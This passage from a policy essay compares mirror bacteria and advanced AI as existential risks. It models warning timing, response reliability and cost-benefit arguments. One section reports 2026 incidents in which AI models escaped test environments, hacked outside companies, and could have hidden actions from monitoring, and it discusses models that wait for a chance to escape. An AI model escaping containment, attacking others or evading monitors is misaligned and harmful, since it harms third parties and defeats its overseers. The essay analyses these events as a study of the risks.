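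A warning shot could even speed up the race. If a government thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance, winning reduces the risk by five percentage points. The worse the disaster looks, the more reason it has to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning shot will work only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable or requiring the winner to share the gains.

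Shah gave a partial answer in 2019. He didn't expect the race to have a single winner or a clear finish line, and he thought the prospect of extinction would make even determined rivals take fewer risks. If he's right, the model overestimates the pressure to race. But rivals would have to believe that their own system is dangerous, as well as the other side's, for this to make them more careful.

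### A timing test

A clear warning is evidence that convinces the people who have the power to act. It comes in time only if

time from clear warning to catastrophe > time to agree + time to carry out

Boisjoly's memo came six months before the launch, but the people in charge never accepted it, so by this definition there was never a clear warning.

If a danger depends on a capability that doubles every four months, and a law takes two years to pass and put into effect, the capability will double six times in those two years, growing by a factor of 64. If the capability is measured by the length of task that a system can complete, and the systems available at the time of the warning can do one-hour jobs, those available when the law takes effect will be able to do 64-hour jobs.

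The law comes in time only if the clear warning arrives while the capability is below 1/64 (1.6%) of the catastrophic level. A system that weak would probably not frighten a parliament into passing a law. If five checkpoints were spread evenly over those two years, people would pass all five before the law applied.

In general, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time):

| Delay after the warning | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 20 years |
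|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.09 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 2 times | 1.07 times |
| 13 years | 550 billion times | 91 times | 1.6 times |

Governments took thirteen years to agree on the ozone treaty. A delay that long would be tolerable in the last column but far too long in the first. Nothing doubles 39 times without meeting some limit, but it would be unwise to count on reaching that limit before the catastrophe.

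A slow danger can be much easier to prevent because people have time to try again if their first attempt fails. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit Earth in 30 years, governments take five years to agree on a mission, and each mission takes ten years to build and fly. The first attempt would finish in year 15, and if it failed, a second could finish by year 25.

A 64-fold increase in capability doesn't mean 64 times as much risk. The increase may matter little if the danger also depends on factories that take a decade to build. But if a system is already close to a dangerous threshold, even one doubling could push it past that threshold.

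Passing the test on average isn't enough when the timing is uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any moment after the warning, with an average wait of three years. If the response takes two years, the catastrophe will come first 49% of the time, even though the average wait is a year longer than the response. To be in time in 99% of cases, people would have to respond within 11 days. Nobody can negotiate a treaty in 11 days, but an agency with existing powers could order a halt.

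### Preparing before the warning

Preparation lets people do some of the slow work before a warning comes. If lawmakers have already spent two years passing a law that lets a regulator halt dangerous work within three months, the capability that doubles every four months will grow only 1.7 times after the warning. The warning can then come as late as when the capability is at 59% of the catastrophic level, instead of 1.6%.

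Better monitoring can also make the warning come earlier. Finding clear evidence a year earlier would be worth three doublings, or a factor of eight. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah favoured outside evaluators with good access to AI companies, because they could build detailed knowledge and wouldn't share the companies' biases.

He had much less faith in companies' promises, since a company can change them. His example was Anthropic's policy on when to add safeguards as its models become more powerful. The first version contained strong commitments, many of which the company later weakened. Shah thought this was reasonable because the best safety measures change as research advances. He works for one of Anthropic's competitors, and companies like to keep their options open, but his example does show that a promise to stop at a checkpoint is weaker than a law that requires it.

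Early preparation can also be wrong. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more writing about AI safety so they could help with the research. Opinion had since moved towards removing such material, partly because it might teach a model how to evade safeguards. Richards and colleagues similarly worry that rules designed for superintelligence could get in the way of solving present problems. For instance, restricting the open release of models might make AI less transparent.

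Planning far ahead is especially hard when a technology changes quickly. A forum post, *rohin shah on agi safety*, quotes Shah as saying that his team often looks three months to five years ahead. The capability that doubles every four months would increase about 33,000 times over a five-year plan, so detailed instructions for the plan's last year would be little more than guesses.

It therefore makes sense to begin with preparations that would help in many cases, such as trained inspectors, legal authority to halt a project, and practice using that authority. These preparations are compatible with Narayanan's advice to "improve resilience", and some would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

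Companies need to prepare too. Shah said that a model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. His team can therefore make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are much quicker to adjust, so a company that has already built them can respond to a warning sooner than one that has to retrain its model.

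These preparations don't help if the people in charge can easily set them aside. *Challenger*'s engineers used a procedure for recommending a delay, but NASA's officials treated launching as the default and expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. A rule agreed in advance could have kept the shuttle on the ground until somebody showed that the seals would work in the cold.

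## The steps applied to mirror bacteria and advanced AI

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least ten years before anyone could build them. Companies were already training and selling advanced AI systems when incidents in 2026 showed that the companies couldn't reliably contain them. For each danger, we can ask whether people can see it, and whether those with power believe in it, have reason to act, can act together, will act in time, and will take measures that work.

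### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution can't produce one, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But biologists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

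In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants from infection. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror molecule often doesn't fit, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that the body uses to identify foreign proteins, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host.

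Mirror bacteria might also spread outside the body, because the viruses and other microbes that kill ordinary bacteria would have trouble attacking them. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought medicines and resistant crops would protect only a small part of what was at risk, since nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Of the three layers of defence, we would therefore have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

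Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so all of this is inference. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the warning. Mirror bacteria would find less food in nature, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect normal cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news). Even after a global catastrophe, enough people might be able to protect themselves and their crops for humanity to recover. These doubts all concern *h*, the risk without a response.

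The warning had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, who worked in countries including Brazil, China, India and the United States. Several had hoped to help create mirror life, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay and recipients of a $3 million grant from 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Most of the 38 doubted at first that mirror bacteria were a major risk. Their conclusion is more credible because some of them gave up a long-held ambition when they reached it.

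They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted funders to refuse to support such work and governments to restrict some of the main components. They asked for no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful drugs.

### From voluntary restraint to a funding ban

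Researchers reacted within two months. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 authors later wrote, in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, that as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

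Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, write however that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell (*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary in Homeland Security News Wire). This and the previous account could both be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal. Scientists who give up the project now lose only a distant ambition, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. In 2040, the same scientists might be a few months from success.

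Public bodies mostly gave advice. British officials consulted experts in January 2025, and the UK government's resulting note, *Mirror life*, stresses that research on individual mirror molecules must be distinguished from research on anything that could reproduce. UKRI, Britain's national research funding agency, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But its recommendation doesn't bind any government, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

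WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions that some scientists would set the limit on research before a complete organism, at mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible".

In July 2026, about 19 months after the warning, the U.S. government issued a rule with penalties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy is dated 20 July and was released publicly on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for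 up to five years, so American universities that depend on federal grants have a strong reason to comply. Institutions must also report dangerous research that they carry out with private money.

A private company that takes no federal money can ignore the ban, though this may keep it from getting federal contracts later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The policy also doesn't list the components that Adamala and colleagues wanted to restrict. A later administration could replace the policy without a vote in Congress, just as the current one did when it replaced a 2024 policy with this one.

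*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published three days after the ban became public but presumably finished before it, says that governments "have not yet articulated policy responses." But one country's funding rule leaves most of the work undone. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is still no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends global rules and the screening of DNA and RNA orders, but these remain proposals. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still explaining the basics to officials who might be new to the subject.

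### Whether the response can stop mirror bacteria

For mirror bacteria, the first three steps have gone well. Experts have seen the danger and described it in public, and those closest to the research believe it is real. The synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone agrees that mirror life is "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Officials are less convinced, because few people outside specialist circles have heard of mirror life.

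Most scientists and governments also have little reason to want mirror bacteria. Their main practical use would be manufacturing mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can make in other ways. Affordable substitutes gave the ozone treaty the same advantage. RAND's researchers list three reasons someone could still try to create mirror bacteria: they don't believe the danger is real, they are confident they can control it, or they mistakenly think mirror life would make a controllable weapon.

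Coordination is harder, because a single participant can undo everyone else's restraint, and the restraint has to last as long as the knowledge does. As an invented example, suppose 50 laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one did would be 14%. With only five capable laboratories, it would be 1.5%. Keeping the work difficult as well as forbidden therefore helps, and Adamala and colleagues want several expensive and time-consuming obstacles in the way of anyone who attempts it.

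RAND's researchers advise the United States to start with the other scientific powers, especially China, and to share its risk assessments openly. They think secrecy is impossible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The 38 authors included scientists working in China, which is a useful start, but scientists can't commit their governments to an agreement.

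The timing looks favourable. Adamala and colleagues put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and Glickstein gives 10 to 30 years. If an international ban took 13 years from the first warning, as the ozone treaty did, it would arrive at the end of 2037. That would be 17 years before mirror life if it takes 30 years to create, but three years after if it takes ten.

RAND's researchers expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. This is one reason Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see the scientists' agreement as a rare opportunity. Relman was one of the 38 scientists, so his support isn't independent. But their point seems right, because it's much easier to stop people from building something nobody has than to take it away later.

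Mirror bacteria would pose no threat if nobody built them, but it is doubtful that a ban could be enforced against a private laboratory or a secret state programme. The Soviet Union hid a far larger biological project for two decades, and mirror life has no treaty of its own and no inspectors.

### What AI companies did after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's reaction. The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

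OpenAI says it immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold then, while smaller runs and product work continued.

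OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the cost will continue, because the company's new monitoring needs, by its own estimate, about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, in the Russian magazine Профиль, reports that figure and also that more than 100 organisations formed an alliance to develop shared security standards for AI agents.

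The new protections didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training of its most capable models the same day. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

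The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had published a separate review from earlier in the year, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

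At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company acting on a warning before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, though OpenAI could still release it later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, some of them as early as April. It said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

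In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a firm that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but it removes the promise to pause when the race is closest. Anthropic's partial pause in August shows that a company may stop some work without having promised to, but pausing some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing development.

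### What governments did

The strongest government powers came from an existing law, the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers took effect 20 days after the Hugging Face attack, but legislators had set the date two years earlier, so the Act belongs in *h* as an existing measure. Only new action, such as an unusually strict use of the powers, would add to *q*, the reliability of the response. Illinois has also passed an audit law for AI developers, which is legally binding, unlike companies' own policies.

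The US government relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. The channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, and it gives the two governments a starting point if they ever want to negotiate limits.

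On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". As long as he holds to that, a binding American limit on the pace of development is unlikely, even if the companies would accept one.

The delays were short by the standards of earlier dangers:

| Warning or incident | Action | Time between them | Legally binding? |
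|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria warning, December 2024 | Asilomar statement | 2 months | No |
| Mirror bacteria warning, December 2024 | US ban on federal funding | 19 months | Yes, for recipients of federal money |
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training | 36 days | No |
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July 2026 | US–China incident channel | 74 days | No |
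| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July 2026 | White House accord | 78 days | No |
| OpenAI containment failure, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Same day | No |

The attack may not have caused the accord or the channel, since governments had other reasons to discuss AI that autumn.

### Two readings of the same summer

Someone who trusts institutions can find a lot of support in this record. In March 2023, no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped training twice, accepted a large running cost and shelved a new model. It also told more than 100 organisations about incidents linked to its agents. It did all this without a new law forcing it to. James, the sceptic who compared humanity to an immune system in the 2023 forecasting project, expected roughly this reaction to a bad event. The companies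 also reacted faster the second time, which suggests that they had learned from the first.

Someone who doubts that institutions will prevent extinction can accept all of those facts. The company chose what to pause and when to resume, and the public learned of the resumption 22 days later. Outside reviewers had not verified the repairs. The pauses covered only part of the work, and the first followed an attack on real companies. If the first serious failure of an AI system were one that humanity couldn't survive, pausing afterwards would not help.

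The disagreement is mostly about what the incidents are evidence for. When a model breaks into another company's computers, its developer risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI therefore had strong private reasons to prevent it from happening again, whatever it thought about extinction. The incidents are good evidence that firms will act on harms they have to answer for, but weaker evidence that they will act on a danger that would almost entirely harm others. The two problems overlap somewhat, because a system that keeps a model from hacking strangers may also keep a more dangerous model from escaping.

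OpenAI's two pauses were also short. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 6% in 11 days. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, and would have had to last about 29 times as long to allow time for a law that takes two years. A company might well accept a month's delay but refuse a two-year one, particularly if its rivals kept going.

So the optimistic reading is right about speed, and it should raise our estimate of how quickly a company can act once it believes its own system is out of control. The record is much weaker evidence about whether companies would hold back for years, because none of them has had to.

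### Whether the response can stop an AI catastrophe

People can see some of the danger. A model that attacks another company leaves traces, and OpenAI reported that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. But METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide actions, and a model that waited for a better opportunity might give no sign. So the 2026 incidents are reassuring mainly about systems that misbehave early and clumsily.

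Belief in the danger from AI has grown somewhat. The companies clearly believe that their models can escape from test environments. But they and their governments may not believe that a future model could kill everyone, and a leader can treat each incident as an ordinary security fault.

Giving up advanced AI would require a much larger sacrifice than giving up mirror bacteria. Advanced AI has no cheap substitute, and a company that stops developing it loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Mirror bacteria offer almost nothing to the people who might build them.

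Coordination has begun. Six companies have signed the accord and two rival governments have agreed to talk, but none of them has agreed to stop if the others do. Because there are few leading developers, a binding agreement would be easier to start, as it would need to cover only a few firms at first. It would still have to include firms in both countries and add new ones as the technology became cheaper.

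Timing is the hardest step. Companies have shown they can stop within a day, but governments need months or years to make a new rule. A halt must also come before an AI system can resist it.

It is also unclear what would work. Blocking internet access and watching models more closely should reduce escapes, but OpenAI had already tightened its security before the September failure. Nobody has shown that these methods would contain a system much more capable than the people guarding it. A long halt would work while it lasted, but researchers would have to use the time to find something better.

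### Putting numbers on the steps

The illustrative values below put numbers on the judgements above so that readers can substitute their own. Each step's percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the percentages gives *q*. *h* is the chance of an existential catastrophe this century if nobody had done anything further after a starting date. For mirror bacteria, that date is just before the December 2024 warning, and for AI it is the beginning of 2026.

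| | Mirror bacteria: low | Mirror bacteria: high | Advanced AI: low | Advanced AI: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a response (*h*) | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| Danger visible | 90% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Warning believed | 90% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Reason to act | 90% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Able to coordinate | 50% | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| In time | 70% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Measure effective | 70% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
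| Reliability of the response (*q*) | 18% | 83% | 1.3% | 63% |
| **Remaining risk, *h*(1 − *q*)** | **0.017%** | **8.2%** | **0.37%** | **30%** |

The lowest estimate of the remaining risk uses the low value of *h* and the high value of every step, and the highest estimate uses the opposite values. The estimates range from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 12 for mirror bacteria, and from about 1 in 270 to 3 in 10 for AI.

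The remaining risk depends more on *h* than on the institutional response in both cases. With *h* for mirror bacteria fixed at 10%, replacing the worst response in the table with the best lowers the remaining risk from 8.2% to 1.7%, a factor of about five. Replacing the high *h* with the low one lowers it by a factor of 100. For AI, the response changes the remaining risk by a factor of less than three, and *h* changes it by a factor of 30. Someone who thinks *h* is well known but has no idea how institutions will behave would choose a narrower range for *h* and wider ranges for the steps, and could find that the response matters more.

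Coordination is the most important step for mirror bacteria. If every step except coordination has its high value, *q* falls from 83% to 44% and the remaining risk more than triples. For AI, the most important step is timing. If only timing lacks its high value, *q* falls from 63% to 21% and the remaining risk roughly doubles.

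## Deciding what the remaining risk means for a choice

Even the lowest remaining risks in those illustrative ranges, 1 in 6,000 for mirror bacteria and 1 in 270 for AI, are higher than 1 in 10,000. But someone can accept that the risk isn't negligible and still conclude (b), that it should not determine what we do, or (c), that one more effort adds little.

### What prevention is worth to people alive today

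When US government agencies regulate cars or air pollution, they value preventing one expected death at roughly $12 million. That is the total 10,000 people would pay if each paid $1,200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

A 0.1% risk of extinction means 330,000 expected deaths among 330 million Americans, so removing it would be worth about $4 trillion. A risk of 1 in 10,000 means 33,000 expected deaths, fewer than occur on American roads in a typical year, but removing it would still be worth about $400 billion. A risk that sounds negligible can therefore justify a large expense if the money would remove it.

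Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports governments spending far more on preventing global catastrophes than they do now, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) to calculate a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

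They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The table shows what it would be worth to the United States on their most cautious assumptions and on ones they consider more reasonable:

| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the decade's risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
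| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

On the cautious assumptions, the package is worth about $510 billion even if we count only Americans who are already alive. For comparison, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

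### Two weak points in the calculation

Ord replied to Shulman and Thornley that officials usually distrust an analysis that uses speculative estimates to justify a large expense. Thornley answered that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high if it is unbiased. His answer helps only if we know the estimate is unbiased, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project disagreed enormously.

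On the cautious assumption, the package removes about 5% of the decade's risk. If we keep that proportion but use the more reasonable values for a life and for discounting, the package is worth its cost only if the risk is at least about a quarter of the figure Shulman and Thornley took from Ord. Ord's figures already account for much of the response he expects. If he expected governments to adopt some of these measures anyway, the package would remove less risk than it seems to.

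This objection applies less to the measures against pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost less than that. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so nobody has to estimate the probability of something unprecedented.

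It is also uncertain whether the spending would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours. By their estimate, 18 or 19 would suffer a global catastrophe within the decade, and the package would have to prevent only one of those catastrophes. This comparison makes the reduction seem modest, but it isn't evidence that the package would achieve it.

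Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models how the best amount to spend depends on how much risk the money can remove. He assumes that the risk from AI is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions across 10 million runs, the best amount averages 8.1%, the result that Andrew Leigh cited, but it is zero in a third of the runs. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were one-fifth as effective.

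The results in Jones's March 2025 draft are hard to reconcile with the value he puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. He appears to compare the whole benefit with one year of the cost instead of ten. If so, under his main assumptions the best amount to spend would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

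That wouldn't refute Shulman and Thornley, who are much more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk, a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Nobody has measured either figure, and Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't tell us exactly what the right number is.

The answer also depends on which government is paying. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values preventing a death at about a fifth as much. The same package would be worth about 1/25 as much to Britain, so it would fail the test there. Countries could share the cost, but they would have to agree on who pays.

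Some precautions cost little money, though. The US ban on funding mirror bacteria costs so little that it passes the test even if the danger is very unlikely, while giving up advanced AI would be very expensive. So even if conclusion (b) is right about an expensive precaution, it can be wrong about a cheap one against the same danger.

### Whether the distant future raises the stakes

Humanity could last for millions of years, so people who give weight to future generations often conclude that preventing extinction is astronomically important. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction weakens this conclusion.

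His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If *r* is 20%, people who survive this century can expect about five centuries of value, counting this one. If *r* is 2%, they can expect 50. In general, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the gain is

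*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A cut of one percentage point is worth more when the risk is low, because the future it protects is longer. Such a cut is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20% and half a century if it is 2%.

In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. That is an enormous benefit, but a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth would gain only a trillionth of it. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

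The gain can be much larger if humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
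|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of death each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to work hard to survive it. If it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. New technology is the main reason for thinking the risk is high now, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Greater international unity would help, but some countries already contain at least 5% of humanity. If such a country came to care about everyone, its concern would increase at most 20-fold, far less than Thorstad thinks would be needed. He leaves open whether AI itself could end the dangerous period.

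Someone who expects institutions to master dangerous technology eventually has more reason to help humanity survive until they do, so it is awkward to dismiss the risk by relying on institutions. Suppose we could halve a remaining 1% risk of extinction this century. If every later century carries a 20% risk, that would add 0.025 centuries to humanity's expected future. If institutions will hold the later risk to 0.1% per century, it would add five centuries, or 200 times as much. This doesn't apply to someone who thinks institutions have already mastered the technology, because hardly any risk would be left to remove.

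The existential risk Kuznets curve is one reason to expect future centuries to be safer, but it assumes that societies choose as well as the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

### Rendall's reply

Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that it is wrong to assume that the risk of extinction stays constant. Some dangers are ongoing, such as nuclear war while the weapons exist, but others may come only once. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, that danger may largely pass. It may also be impossible to build such an AI, and whether it's possible doesn't change from one century to the next.

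Rendall thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a small chance of this makes surviving this century much more valuable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk after this century will be only 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20%. If we survive this century, we can expect 10,000 more centuries in the first case and five in the second, for an average of about 505. If we instead averaged the two risks and treated the result as constant, we would expect only about five.

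When a reader asked Rendall why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was a subjective judgement. But with 0.5% in the same example, the average would still be 55 centuries. Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a short dangerous period followed by great safety can restore astronomical value. He replies that several objections can each "shed zeroes" from the estimate, so no single one has to defeat it.

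Rendall also argues, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, that space settlements could make humanity safer. Some might deliberately cut themselves off, which would protect them from dangers that spread through information. A commenter replied that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach the other planets too, since today's spacecraft can get to Pluto in about ten years.

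Rendall seems right that uncertainty about future risk raises the value of survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the probability we give to a very safe future. A donor choosing between preventing extinction and reducing poverty may have to estimate that probability. A government often doesn't, because the benefit to living people may already justify the cheaper precautions. Thorstad accepts that his argument gives little reason to reject such measures.

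Governments have to decide how much to spend on measures that mostly help future people, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would base the budget on what citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year. They think it would be wrong to impose far greater burdens than citizens are willing to bear. Ord objects that people rightly admire some leaders for acting ahead of public opinion, as when governments ended slavery.

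### When one more effort adds little

The remaining risk is *h*(1 − *q*), so raising *q* by one percentage point lowers it by *h*/100, whatever *q* already is. If *h* is 10%, raising *q* from 50% to 51% lowers the remaining risk from 5% to 4.9%, and raising *q* from 98% to 99% lowers it from 0.2% to 0.1%. Each change lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's package was supposed to.

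So a reliable response doesn't by itself make more effort pointless, but it usually makes the next percentage point harder to gain. Going from 50% to 51% means preventing one failure in 50, while going from 98% to 99% means preventing half of the remaining failures, and by then people have usually made the easy improvements. A point can also be hard to gain when *q* is low, if nobody knows what would work.

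Shulman and Thornley illustrate how one measure can reduce the value of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a network for detecting new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is adopted second would reduce it by only 0.25.

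The opposite happens when several steps must all succeed. Suppose someone can raise the reliability of one step in a four-step response from 50% to 60%. This raises *q* by 1.3 percentage points if the other three steps each work half the time, and by 7.3 points if they each work 90% of the time. One person's effort therefore achieves more when other people do their parts well, so trust in them is a reason to help.

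It also matters what other people would have done. If a charity pays for a laboratory inspection that a ministry had already budgeted for, the ministry can save its money and the laboratory is no safer. Taking a job at a regulator may add little if the next candidate would have done it almost as well. Here, effort *replaces* what others would have done, and (c) is close to the truth, unless the money or person it frees goes to something equally useful.

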